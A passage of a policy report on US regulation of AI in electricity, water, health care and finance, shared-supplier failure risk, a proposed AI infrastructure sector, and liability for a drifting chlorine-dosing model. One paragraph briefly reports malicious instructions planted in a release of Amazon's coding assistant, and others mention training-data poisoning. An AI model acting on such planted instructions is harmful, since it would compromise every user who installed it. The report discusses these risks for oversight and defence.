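Much of the AI that hospitals use is outside FDA's authority. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative work. It also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

| What the AI does | Does FDA review it as a device? |
|---|---|
| Looks for strokes in brain scans | Yes |
| Suggests a treatment from a patient's records and shows its reasons | Often not |
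| Schedules operations or nurses | No |
| Controls the ventilation in an operating theatre | No |

The last two can still hurt patients. A scheduling model might leave a ward short of nurses, and a ventilation model might fail to maintain the air pressure that keeps germs out of an operating theatre. Other parts of HHS have some power over these risks. Hospitals that take payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must have adequate nursing staff and proper ventilation, and state inspectors or private accrediting bodies check that they do. Like the chlorine rule, these requirements apply to the result and don't require anyone to test the model before the hospital turns it on.

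FDA's boundary for software that advises doctors has already caused problems. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although FDA had not reviewed it. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and still produced many alerts. FDA review might have exposed these failures before so many hospitals installed the model, but it might also have missed them, since a model can perform well on the maker's data and badly in another hospital.

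In draft guidance published in January 2025, FDA asked makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor the devices' performance after sale, including any loss of accuracy over time. But in January 2026 it relaxed its approach to software that advises doctors, which probably leaves more of that software without review.

### Finance

The Treasury leads the financial sector. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau within the Treasury, supervise most banks. Their examiners read a bank's internal documents and question its staff, and the agencies can order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices.

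Banks have relied on statistical models for decades to decide who gets a loan or to spot suspicious payments, and supervisors published detailed guidance on the risks in 2011. The three supervisors replaced that guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026, though people still cite it as current. The supervisors also withdrew related documents on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

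The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a machine learning model that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that advises customers or an agent that moves their money. The supervisors intend to ask for public comments on AI separately (Leung, 2026, *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*).

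The Federal Reserve's advice to banks is good, and much of it would suit a water plant. Banks should test a model before using it, keep a list of their models and compare predictions with what happened. The Federal Reserve also recommends "effective challenge", which means review by independent experts with enough standing in the company to get a model changed. If a supplier will not reveal how its model works, the bank should still check how well it performs. Banks should also look for models that could fail together because they share data or assumptions.

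The definition of model risk covers only "adverse financial consequences", so a bank might give a low rating to a model that costs it little but treats its customers badly. In its roadmap, by contrast, NERC scored risks by their effect on the grid and ignored the financial cost. Each agency was doing the job Congress gave it, but neither method counts all the harm that people might suffer.

The guidance is voluntary, but supervisors also have binding powers. The Federal Reserve warns in a footnote that they may still act if a bank's poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank may not know that its practices are unacceptable until an examiner says so.

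Supervisors can also examine companies that perform certain services for banks, so they may be able to inspect an AI supplier directly. Since 2022, banks have had to notify their supervisor within 36 hours of a computer incident that seriously disrupts their business, which can include a software failure with no attacker. Suppliers must warn their bank customers about serious disruptions lasting four hours or more. But if a lending model keeps running and makes poor decisions, the bank may not have to report it.

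### Comparing the four sectors

| | Electricity | Water | Health care | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Department of Energy | EPA | HHS | Treasury |
| Main regulators | FERC, with NERC; states for local lines | EPA and states | FDA for devices; other parts of HHS for hospitals | Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC for most banks |
| Binding rules that apply to AI in use | Security and operating standards for the main grid | Water quality limits; risk assessments by larger systems | Device rules; hospital safety requirements | Ban on unsafe practices; incident reporting |
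| Who inspects | NERC and regional bodies | Mostly states | FDA inspects makers; states and accreditors inspect hospitals | Bank examiners |
| Issued on AI in 2025 and 2026 | Risk scenario; proposed data center standards | No AI rule found | Guidance on AI devices and advice to doctors | Model guidance that leaves out generative AI and agents |

These differences mostly reflect the older problems Congress wrote the underlying laws to address, such as blackouts, bank failures, harmful medical products and dirty water, rather than how dangerous AI is in each sector. Agencies can apply to AI only the powers those laws give them. As a result, a bank using a loan model faces much closer supervision, even though a bad dosing model could hurt more people than a bad loan model.

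The structure of each industry probably matters as well. Power companies share a grid, so each has a reason to want rules for the others. The government insures bank deposits, so it has money at stake when a bank is badly run. Most of the nearly 49,500 community water systems are not connected to one another, so an accident at one usually harms only the people it serves. This makes it easier for Congress to leave the matter to states and towns.

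### The dispute over binding minimum rules

The water sector has the most debate over whether to add binding rules. In July 2026, cyberattacks were reported on water systems in at least seven states. House members were already considering in May whether the sector needed more money or EPA needed more authority, according to *AI-fueled cyberattacks threaten water sector, experts say* (Willson, 2026).

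Several water associations support a system like the one in electricity, in which an independent organisation would write cybersecurity standards for water systems and EPA would oversee it, as FERC oversees NERC. If Congress gave that organisation authority over AI failures as well as attacks, it could require a separate sensor wherever a model sets a chemical dose. The associations' support suggests that even some of the industry's representatives think voluntary measures are not enough, though they may simply want utilities to help write the rules instead of leaving them to EPA.

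The Congressional Research Service points out that the comparison with electricity is imperfect. A failure on the transmission network can spread across several states, while a failure at a water system usually stays in one community. This weakens the case for identical national rules, but there is still a case for some minimum because a single water system can serve millions of people.

Cost is the most practical objection. Suppose an outside engineer charges $30,000 a year to test an AI dosing system, whatever the size of the plant. A utility with 120,000 households would pay 25 cents per household, while one with 1,200 would pay $25. The small utility might drop the AI, which could be the right decision, or it might delay repairing a leaking main to pay for the test.

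An exemption for community water systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer would solve much of this problem and still leave most customers covered. According to the Congressional Research Service, these systems make up 81 percent of the total but together have only 7 percent of the customers.

But NERC's experience shows that exemptions can become riskier as an industry changes. Its lighter rules for low-impact equipment made sense when most of the grid's important machinery was in the stricter categories. Then companies built many smaller plants, and the share of equipment under the lighter rules grew. NERC now worries that an attacker could strike many small sites at once. Small water utilities could face a similar problem without an attacker if they all buy the same dosing model, because one flaw could affect all of them at once.

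Opponents also argue that rules become outdated, and some of the evidence comes from NERC itself. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the industry was changing faster than the standards. In a hypothetical scenario in the roadmap, a utility cancels a cloud security product while waiting to learn whether the CIP standards allow it, and intruders then spend more than 200 days in its network unnoticed. NERC considered the danger plausible enough to list as a risk.

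Some people question whether water inspectors know enough about cybersecurity to enforce the rules, and the inspectors presumably know even less about machine learning. Collecting utilities' risk assessments in one place would also attract hackers, as the federal clearinghouse for software flaws might.

Binding rules can stay useful as technology changes, at least where a regulator can measure the result. EPA's 1989 chlorine minimum applies to an AI dosing system without any change to its wording. The requirement to record software versions has become much less useful, because a supplier can now change a tool's behaviour without changing the version. A baseline rule for AI in water could therefore set a maximum error, require an independent measurement, and let each utility choose its technology. This would not work for hospital scheduling, where the harm is harder to measure and to trace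 to the software. There, a regulator would probably have to require tests of the model itself and update them as models change.

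## Shared AI suppliers and the proposal for an AI sector

If hundreds of small water utilities bought the same dosing model, one flaw could affect all of them in the same week. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail at once because they share a component or supplier. In a cascade, one failure triggers the next, as when a blackout stops the pumps at a waterworks and a hospital then runs out of water. *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) distinguished both from an escalating failure, in which trouble in one system worsens separate trouble in another.

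A generator at the waterworks would stop the cascade by keeping the pumps running, but it would not protect against the faulty dosing model. A second copy of the model would have the same flaw, so the utility would need a backup that works differently, such as an independent chlorine sensor.

### Ten utilities and one supplier

Suppose ten utilities each face a 1 percent chance of an AI failure every year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10^20. If every failure comes from an update that one supplier sends to all ten, all ten fail together, and the chance is 1 in 100.

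| | Independent failures | One shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one utility fails in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail in a year | 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of no failure at all in 20 years | 13% | 82% |

The average is the same in both cases, but the shared supplier would probably look safer because it has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without a failure.

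Real utilities fall somewhere in between. If one failure in ten comes from the shared supplier and the rest are local, all ten utilities will fail together about once in a thousand years, which is 10^17 times as often as if their failures were fully independent. Reliability engineers call the shared portion the beta factor, and even a small one accounts for nearly all the risk of a simultaneous failure.

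Ten failures at once may also do more than ten times the harm of one. A single utility can borrow engineers and water tankers from its neighbours, but the neighbours will have none to spare if their own systems have failed.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Public evidence on concentration is better for cloud computing than for AI in plants. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received about 60 percent of worldwide cloud infrastructure spending in 2025, according to the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Atlantic Council's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (2023) examined cloud use in health care, transport, energy, defence and finance. It identified a risk of "compounded dependence", which MeriTalk's *Cloud Policy Must Evolve to Address Unique Risks, Report Warns* describes as many organisations relying on a few shared systems whose failure could bring down the rest.

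The usual claim about AI is that a handful of companies build the foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use to build products. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that these companies' training data overlap substantially, so models from different makers could share a weakness. It cites a NIST warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations make important decisions with the same model and so tend to make the same mistakes. The paper gives no market shares for infrastructure. Larry Clinton's survey of security chiefs in five sectors also found the same models and providers in all five, but he did not publish a count.

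An incident in July 2025 shows how far one compromised AI product could reach. An attacker got malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the instructions failed to run only because the attacker made a syntax error.

No public count appears to exist of how many water or power plants use the same predictive model. These models often come from equipment makers or specialist firms, which may have no connection to the well-known AI companies. The use of control equipment gives a rough idea of how widely a model could be shared. In November 2023, Iranian hackers took over a Unitronics controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the plant into manual operation. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a paper from the American Security Project, a Washington research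 group, notes that water utilities widely use controllers of this type. If the makers of such controllers add AI to them, thousands of plants could end up with the same model without having chosen it.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-documented recent failure of a shared supplier occurred on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon security software. The file made Falcon read a 21st input when only 20 existed, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

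Hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres lost their dispatch systems. Parametrix, a company that models insurance losses, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Health care companies lost about $1.9 billion of that and banks about $1.2 billion.

The crashes were a common-cause failure, and they set off cascading failures. At Delta Air Lines, the system that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the disruption, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other airlines recovered much sooner, so the shared update accounts for only part of Delta's losses.

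The incident involved neither an attacker nor a faulty AI model, but a supplier could send out a bad model in the same way. The damage might take longer to notice, because a chlorine estimator with a bad update would keep displaying plausible numbers instead of failing visibly, as a computer does when it crashes to a blue screen.

CrowdStrike's business also falls within the information technology sector, which CISA already led, but that did not make the company test the file properly or send it to a few customers first.

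### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation published its proposal in August 2026. It wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector in a national security memorandum. Its argument has five premises:

1. Government, banks, energy companies and software developers now depend on AI so heavily that losing it could do debilitating harm.
2. A few companies build the models that the others use, so one compromised model could affect many sectors.
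3. AI faces threats that other sectors do not, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.
4. No existing authority covers these risks adequately, and each company's defences protect only that company.
5. Designation would bring a lead agency, shared information, incident reporting and security standards.

The group draws on criteria that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) proposed for judging possible new sectors. The department asked whether the candidate is a logical collection of assets, whether it provides a common function, whether its disruption could be debilitating, whether existing arrangements leave risks unaddressed, and whether its members need a partnership beyond those they already have. A candidate should meet all five criteria, but the department described the process as a deliberation, "not a fixed algorithm".

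The paper proposes only an "AI-specific" lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, a co-author, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because of its legal mission and its experience with problems that cross sectors.

#### Use and dependence

The evidence for the first premise mostly measures how often people use AI. One survey the group cites found that 64 percent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, and another found that 51 percent of professional programmers used it daily. But a programmer whose AI assistant stops working can still write code, though more slowly. The group also cites a 2025 study in which only 5 percent of organisations had put a generative AI tool built for business into full use. That figure is probably out of date, but it shows how large the gap between trying a tool and depending on it can be.

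A better test would be to turn the AI off for a day and see which services stop. The grid operator whose staff can still read outage reports themselves would pass easily, but a utility that had dismissed the people who knew how to schedule its pumps might lose service. This dependence is likely to grow as operators lose their manual skills, so the premise may become true even if the present evidence for it is thin.

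#### Whether the threats are new

Poisoned training data is a serious infrastructure risk because it can change what a model does for every customer. Weight theft and distillation (copying a model by using its answers) are weaker grounds for designation. Both can cost a developer its investment and give a hostile government a powerful tool, but the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure is about the harm from a system's "incapacity or destruction", and the original model keeps working after it is copied.

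Physical attacks fit the definition better. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. But the drones damaged buildings, which governments have long experience protecting.

### Where the boundary would lie

Americans for Responsible Innovation would include in the AI sector any organisation, facility, technology or industry whose "primary purpose" is building, training, deploying or running AI systems. It divides the sector into four parts: models and their software, computing facilities, specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Other infrastructure would count if it were built specifically for AI, so a power station on a data center's campus would be included.

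The phrase "primary purpose" would exclude some of the suppliers that matter most to plants. Suppose a start-up sells only chlorine estimators, and a pump manufacturer builds an estimator with the same flaw into its controllers. The start-up would belong to the AI sector, but the manufacturer would not, because its main business is pumps. Amazon and Microsoft would be hard to place, since the same data center may run a language model, a hospital's records and a shop's website. The group proposes that CISA and NIST settle such cases by assessing systems according to their capability, use and potential harm.

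The American Security Project proposes a narrower sector made up only of AI data centers, with CISA as its lead agency. This boundary would be easier to apply because inspectors can find a data center more easily than a model. But such a sector would do little about a model that runs in a secure data center and gives bad advice to several utilities.

### What the information technology sector already covers

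The information technology sector includes software developers and service providers, so most AI companies probably belong to it already. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects the government to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure eventually, through either a new sector or existing ones such as information technology. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that federal policy mostly treated AI data centers as ordinary data centers, without separate cybersecurity requirements.

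This weakens the claim that no existing sector covers AI, though the industry may still get too little attention. An official responsible for thousands of software companies may have little time for training data. Instead of a new sector, the government could create an AI subsector, as it did in 2017 when it made elections a subsector of government facilities. An AI subsector could have its own council and specialists without a new lead agency. The proposed AI information-sharing center would meet some of the same need, if it opens.

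The Department of Homeland Security also warned in 2021 that too many sectors could fragment the work, and noted that the United States already had well above the average number in an international survey. A new sector would not be unusual, however, because the country had changed its list at least 12 times since 1996 and added critical manufacturing in 2008.

### Powers and services

Designation would mainly give AI companies access to services. Hayden listed help with incidents, cybersecurity software, threat intelligence and access to a federal network-monitoring programme, often free of charge. These might benefit small AI suppliers considerably. The largest AI companies need free software less, but might value classified warnings about foreign hackers.

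Neither President Biden's 2024 memorandum nor section 665d gives lead agencies new authority over companies, so the American Security Project overstates their power when it says they have "authority to set minimum security requirements". If CISA led an AI sector and a developer refused to test its updates, CISA could still only advise the developer.

Incident reporting is a partial exception. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that designation would bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. But CISA's proposed rule would already cover large companies in any of the 16 sectors, so a big developer might have to report as an information technology company anyway. The duty also concerns cyber incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that had only become less accurate.

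The group implicitly recognises this limit in its other recommendations, which ask Congress to let the government set security baselines and to have a CISA task force develop "enforceable security standards" with AI companies. Congress could do both without designating a sector. The proposal's strongest measures therefore depend on legislation, and the designation would mostly help to organise the work.

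### Who would lead

Hayden predicted a bureaucratic fight over which agency would lead, as the Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have become more prominent in AI policy. The White House's AI task force has no visible CISA member, which suggests that CISA might not win. Commerce led the information and communications sector under the 1998 directive but lost that role when the government consolidated infrastructure work in DHS.

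Each candidate to lead the AI sector has a different advantage. CISA knows the operators and already coordinates the sectors. Commerce contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose specialists work on testing models. The Treasury runs the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Two departments could share the lead, as pairs of departments do in the food and transportation sectors, but the Department of Homeland Security found in 2021 that neither the law nor the presidential directive explained how shared leadership should work.

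Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management center, thought the agency was well placed to lead. He warned against adding another sector and telling it to work like the others, because the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they function. CISA has lost about a third of its staff, which makes the warning more pressing.

### What happened to space and cloud computing

The space industry's supporters made a similar case and failed. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security recommended evaluating two possible new sectors, space and the bioeconomy, which includes biotechnology. *Time to Designate Space Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (Cilluffo, Montgomery and colleagues, 2023) answered yes to all five of the department's questions about space. Power grids and banks rely on satellites for precise timing, and in February 2022 Russian hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat,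 interrupting internet service across Europe. The paper proposed that NASA lead the sector, with more money but no regulatory role.

The 2024 memorandum added neither sector, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024) reported. Chris Inglis, then the national cyber director, had already doubted the idea, saying in README's *Space hacking risks pose cyber policy test for Biden admin* that "risk does not neatly align to sector boundaries". The Cipher Brief's *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack* blamed the Federal Senior Leadership Council, which struggles to agree on bold changes because it works by consensus.

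Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI meets the conditions for a separate sector, and that space did not because regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission already oversaw parts of the industry. But the officials it quotes said a separate space sector did not make sense because space was already so much a part of "many different sectors". That objection applies at least as strongly to AI, and the group's own evidence that AI is used across government, finance, energy and software supports it.

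Cloud computing raised the boundary problem earlier. In 2023, Yinuo Geng argued in CSIS's *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won’t Enhance Security* that the industry changed too quickly to define, and that designation would add little because companies already had a commercial reason to restore service quickly. Many security failures came from customers who had misconfigured their cloud storage, so Geng recommended clearer contracts and better training for each industry.

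Her point about customers applies well to AI, since a utility can connect a good model to a bad sensor. The argument from competition is less persuasive for common-cause failures, because a supplier that causes an outage may lose customers but does not automatically bear the losses of every hospital and airline that relied on it.

### Listing individual companies

The government could avoid defining an AI sector by identifying the suppliers whose failure would affect the most people. It could use the list of systemically important entities, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants AI companies on that list. Hayden noted that ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for the coordinating councils, also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. A pump manufacturer with AI in ten thousand controllers could then get attention regardless of its primary purpose.

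CISA would first have to find that manufacturer. A supplier to many small utilities may look unimportant to each of them, and no federal body collects a full list of which plants use which models. Listing the manufacturer also would not require anyone to test anything.

The European Union has tried a stronger version in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology suppliers. Supervisors used the registers to identify suppliers that many firms shared, and in November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies, make recommendations and fine those that refuse to cooperate. A similar register for American water utilities would cost little compared with creating a new sector, although small utilities would need help finding out what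 AI their equipment contains.

### AI inside a power or water plant

None of these designations would determine who checks the chlorine estimator. The AI sector's lead agency would deal mainly with developers, while EPA would continue to deal with the utility. If the estimator became less accurate because the town changed its water source, each agency could reasonably think the other was responsible. The utility would still have no general duty to test the model, and a national standard for data center security would not reveal the error.

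Americans for Responsible Innovation also discusses threats mostly in terms of attackers with the intention and ability to do harm, which does not describe a drifting model. The group mentions people's tendency to trust automated advice too much, citing a review of 74 studies, but its main recommendations concern security. A plant's local model would also keep running if every large AI data center went offline, so protecting those centers may do little for the plant.

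Suppliers and operators can reduce the common-cause risk more directly. A supplier with ten utility customers could send an update to one of them a week before the others, which could confine a fault to a single plant if it appears quickly. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its outage. A utility can keep the previous version ready to restore and make sure a backup from another company does not use the same underlying model or cloud service.

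Staged releases work less well against slow errors. An estimator that drifts by 0.02 milligrams per litre a week would look almost perfect after a one-week trial, and the supplier would then send it to the other nine utilities. Each utility would still need its own chlorine measurements, and someone would have to compare them across all ten to see that the fault was in the shared model.

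## Who is responsible when an AI system fails

Suppose the drifting chlorine estimator makes people ill. The town has 10,000 residents and takes its water from wells, so the federal chlorine rule for river and lake water does not apply. By week 40 the water contains a fifth of the intended chlorine. Heavy rain washes manure into a well, and 300 people fall sick. The utility blames the model. The developer replies that the utility opened a new well without telling anyone. Both point out that the installer connected the alarm to the same estimate as the controller.

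They may all be right, partly because "responsible" can mean at least four things:

- having the task of preventing the failure, such as testing a water sample by hand every week
- owing a legal duty, which a court or regulator can enforce
- being accountable, or obliged to explain afterwards what happened
- being liable, or obliged to pay for the loss

Different people or organizations can hold each of these responsibilities. An employee may have the task of testing the water, while the utility owes the legal duty, its managers have to explain the failure, and its insurer pays.

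A similar failure occurred without AI in Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000. Rain carried bacteria from manure into a shallow well. About 2,300 people fell ill, and seven died. Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, found that the utility's staff had used too little chlorine for years and falsified their records. A continuous chlorine monitor on the well would have prevented the outbreak. Provincial inspectors had missed the problem, and a private laboratory that found the bacteria told only the utility because no regulation required it to tell the health authorities. The two brothers who ran the utility pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and Ontario taxpayers paid more than C$70 million in compensation.

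### The chlorine failure, party by party

In the American example, the utility operates the plant. An integrator, a company that connects equipment from several suppliers, installed the estimator. Another company developed the model, and a third made the flow and temperature sensors it uses. The state enforces drinking water rules. EPA oversees the state as a regulator and also leads the sector.

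| | Task of preventing it | Legal duty | Has to explain it | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Compare the estimate with real measurements | Meet water quality rules and take reasonable care | To the state and its customers, if it breaks a rule | Probably first, but often only up to a limit |
| Integrator | Keep the alarm separate from the controller | Perform its contract and take reasonable care | If a contract or lawsuit requires it | Possibly |
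| Model developer | Test the model, state its limits and warn of faults | General negligence and product law | If a contract or lawsuit requires it | Uncertain |
| Sensor maker | Supply accurate sensors | General negligence and product law | If a contract or lawsuit requires it | Only if a sensor was defective |
| State regulator | Inspect the plant | Enforce water rules, none of them about models | To the legislature and governor | Rarely |
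| EPA as lead agency | Advise and coordinate | Section 665d | To Congress and its auditors | Almost never |
| Nobody | Compare the model's errors across all its customers | Test the model for drift after installation | Explain the whole chain of events | Losses above the limits, which stay with the people harmed |

The last row matters most. A careful utility could voluntarily fill the second gap but not the first, because it measures only its own water. The developer could fill the first gap if customers sent it their measurements. DHS's 2024 framework recommended roughly this but did not require it.

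Contracts can assign some of these tasks in advance. One reason CISA gives for operators and suppliers to agree on their roles is to avoid "liability and confusion" after an incident. A good contract would specify who checks the estimator after the town opens a new well. But it would not bind the 300 residents who got sick, because they did not sign it.

### The argument that the operator is responsible

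Many people would hold the utility responsible for all of it. The argument has three premises:

1. The operator chose to use the AI system.
2. The operator controls the system, since it can limit what the system does or switch it off.
3. Whoever chooses and controls a dangerous system should be responsible for the harm it causes.

Federal policy comes close to this position. President Biden's 2024 memorandum gave operators primary responsibility for managing most risks to their own assets. CISA's guidance for operators states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". This rules out holding the model responsible but does not specify which people are.

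The argument has strengths. Only the utility can routinely sample the town's water, and only it knows when it opens a new well. Residents also know to complain to the utility, but may never have heard of the developer.

Opaque models make the second premise harder to defend. If the engineers cannot tell how the estimator turns flow and temperature into a chlorine level, they can switch it off but may not know when they should. A defender of the argument can reply that the engineers don't need to understand the model, because a separate sensor would reveal the error. This reply is convincing for chlorine, but less so for a model that predicts generator failures, where the only independent check may be to take the generator apart.

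Suppliers' updates weaken the first two premises. If a utility approves a model in March and the supplier replaces it on its own servers in June, the utility did not choose the new model. The utility could insist on approving updates, but it may miss security fixes if it refuses them all, and it has little real control if it accepts them without testing.

Contracts weaken the third premise. Software suppliers often limit what they will pay a customer to about a year's fees. If the utility pays $60,000 a year for the estimator and a fault in the model costs it $5 million, it might recover only $60,000. The utility agreed to this limit and may have paid a lower price as a result, but the developer still has little financial reason to prevent a failure whose cost falls almost entirely on others.

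Small utilities may not have made a meaningful choice to use AI. An AI estimator might arrive inside a replacement controller, and a utility with one technician may not notice it. A utility that cannot supervise an AI system should not buy one as a separate product, but avoiding AI is harder if every available controller contains it.

#### Divided responsibility

Sharing responsibility may make everyone less careful, which is the best reply to all these objections. Suppose a failure would cost $10 million and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, an average loss of $100,000 a year. An annual check costing $40,000 would prevent the failure. A utility that had to bear the whole loss would pay for the check. If the utility, integrator and developer each bore a third, each would face an average annual loss of about $33,000, and none would gain by paying for the check alone. They could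 agree to split the bill, but each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

When many utilities share a supplier, testing by the developer can cost less than separate checks by each utility. If 200 utilities use the model and a faulty update could harm any of them, 200 separate checks would cost $8 million a year, while the developer might catch the same fault with $200,000 of testing before release. Making each operator solely responsible would then leave the testing to those who spend the most on it. In theory the utilities could pay the developer to test the model, but 200 small towns would find that difficult to organise.

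The argument is persuasive about measuring the water, but much less so about defects in a shared model. Divided responsibility is dangerous mainly when several people are left with the same task. The utility can take the weekly sample and the developer can test updates without that problem, provided each bears the consequences of neglecting its own job, which American law only partly ensures.

### Negligence

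The residents would probably begin by suing for negligence. They would have to show that the utility owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injuries.

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

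*B* < *P* × *L*

In the earlier example of an unsafe dosing model, the annual test costs $100,000 (*B*) and the expected loss is 1 percent of $32 million, or $320,000 (*P* × *L*), so a utility that skipped the test would be negligent. Liability for negligence makes the utility bear its customers' losses as well as its own, which gives it a reason to pay for the test. Lawfare likewise argues that the prospect of judgments or costly settlements can make developers of frontier AI more careful.

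Following common practice might not protect the utility. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them. A court might similarly find that a dosing system needs an independent sensor even if most utilities do without one. CISA's guidance is voluntary, but the residents' lawyers could cite it as evidence of what a careful operator would do.

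Proving what went wrong inside a model is harder. The residents can show that the utility never sampled the water, but they may be unable to identify the developer's mistake in training. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. If a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help people harmed by opaque models. The chlorine case might still be hard, because the developer could argue that estimators are expected to become inaccurate after a change of wells and that the utility should have recalibrated this one.

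### Product liability

People injured by a defective product can often sue its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A product may be defective because of a mistake in making it, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. In many states, the test for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In the chlorine case, the alternative could be an estimator that compares its output with a cheap sensor's reading and raises an alarm when the two differ.

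Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. They have often treated it as a service or as information, which product liability law does not cover. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot to proceed, but the parties agreed to settle before trial. A model built into a controller is easier to treat as part of a product than one a utility uses over the internet, so two towns with the same model could have different rights.

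The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, would let people sue AI developers over defective designs. Unless the design was manifestly unreasonable, plaintiffs would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Even if an estimator is a product, product liability rules mainly cover injury and property damage. A factory that closes for a week because the town has no safe water would usually have no claim under them for its lost sales. The utility would also have difficulty recovering its own financial losses under these rules, so it would have to rely on its contract, with the $60,000 limit.

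### What utilities and governments do not have to pay

Negligence law can make a utility take its customers' losses into account only if the utility has to pay for them, and often it does not. Private utilities sell power and water on terms approved by state regulators, and these terms commonly exclude liability for service interruptions caused by ordinary negligence. The usual justification is that unlimited claims would raise everyone's bills.

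Courts have also limited utilities' liability. In 1928 New York's highest court ruled that a water company did not have to pay the owner of a warehouse that burned down when the hydrants lacked pressure. In 1985 the same court ruled against a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase during the 1977 New York blackout. The power company's gross negligence had caused the blackout, but the court held that it owed him no duty on the stairs because his landlord was the customer for the building's common areas. The judges feared crushing liability to millions of people. Not every state follows these rulings, but a pump schedule that emptied a town's tank during a fire could raise the same issue as the 1928 case.

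Towns and cities own many water systems, and state law often protects them as well. Texas, for example, limits a city's liability for injuries to $250,000 per person and $500,000 per occurrence. If that limit applied to the 300 sick residents, they would receive an average of less than $1,700 each. It would also weaken the incentive to take precautions under Hand's formula. The utility in the earlier example would be liable for at most $500,000 of its customers' $30 million loss, so it would face an average loss of $25,000 a year and save money by skipping the $100,000 test.

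The residents could also try to sue the federal government, but its agencies are immune except where Congress has allowed lawsuits. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims but excludes those based on "discretionary" functions, meaning decisions that involve judgement about policy. This exclusion would almost certainly cover EPA's decision not to propose a rule on dosing models and its choices about how to carry out its loosely worded duties under section 665d.

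This immunity has limits. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that the government had allegedly licensed without test data its own rules required. The Court reasoned that officials have no discretion to ignore a specific instruction. In 2019 a federal judge also refused to dismiss a suit over EPA's slow response to lead in the water of Flint, Michigan, but did not decide whether the agency was at fault.

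An agency therefore runs less legal risk if its rules are vague. Residents might have a claim if EPA ordered inspectors to check every AI dosing system for an independent sensor and an inspector skipped one, but not if EPA had only recommended the checks. Protecting policy choices from lawsuits is reasonable, since judges are poorly placed to decide how EPA should spend a limited budget. But it means a lead agency that does little answers mainly to Congress and the president.

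### Proposals to make developers pay

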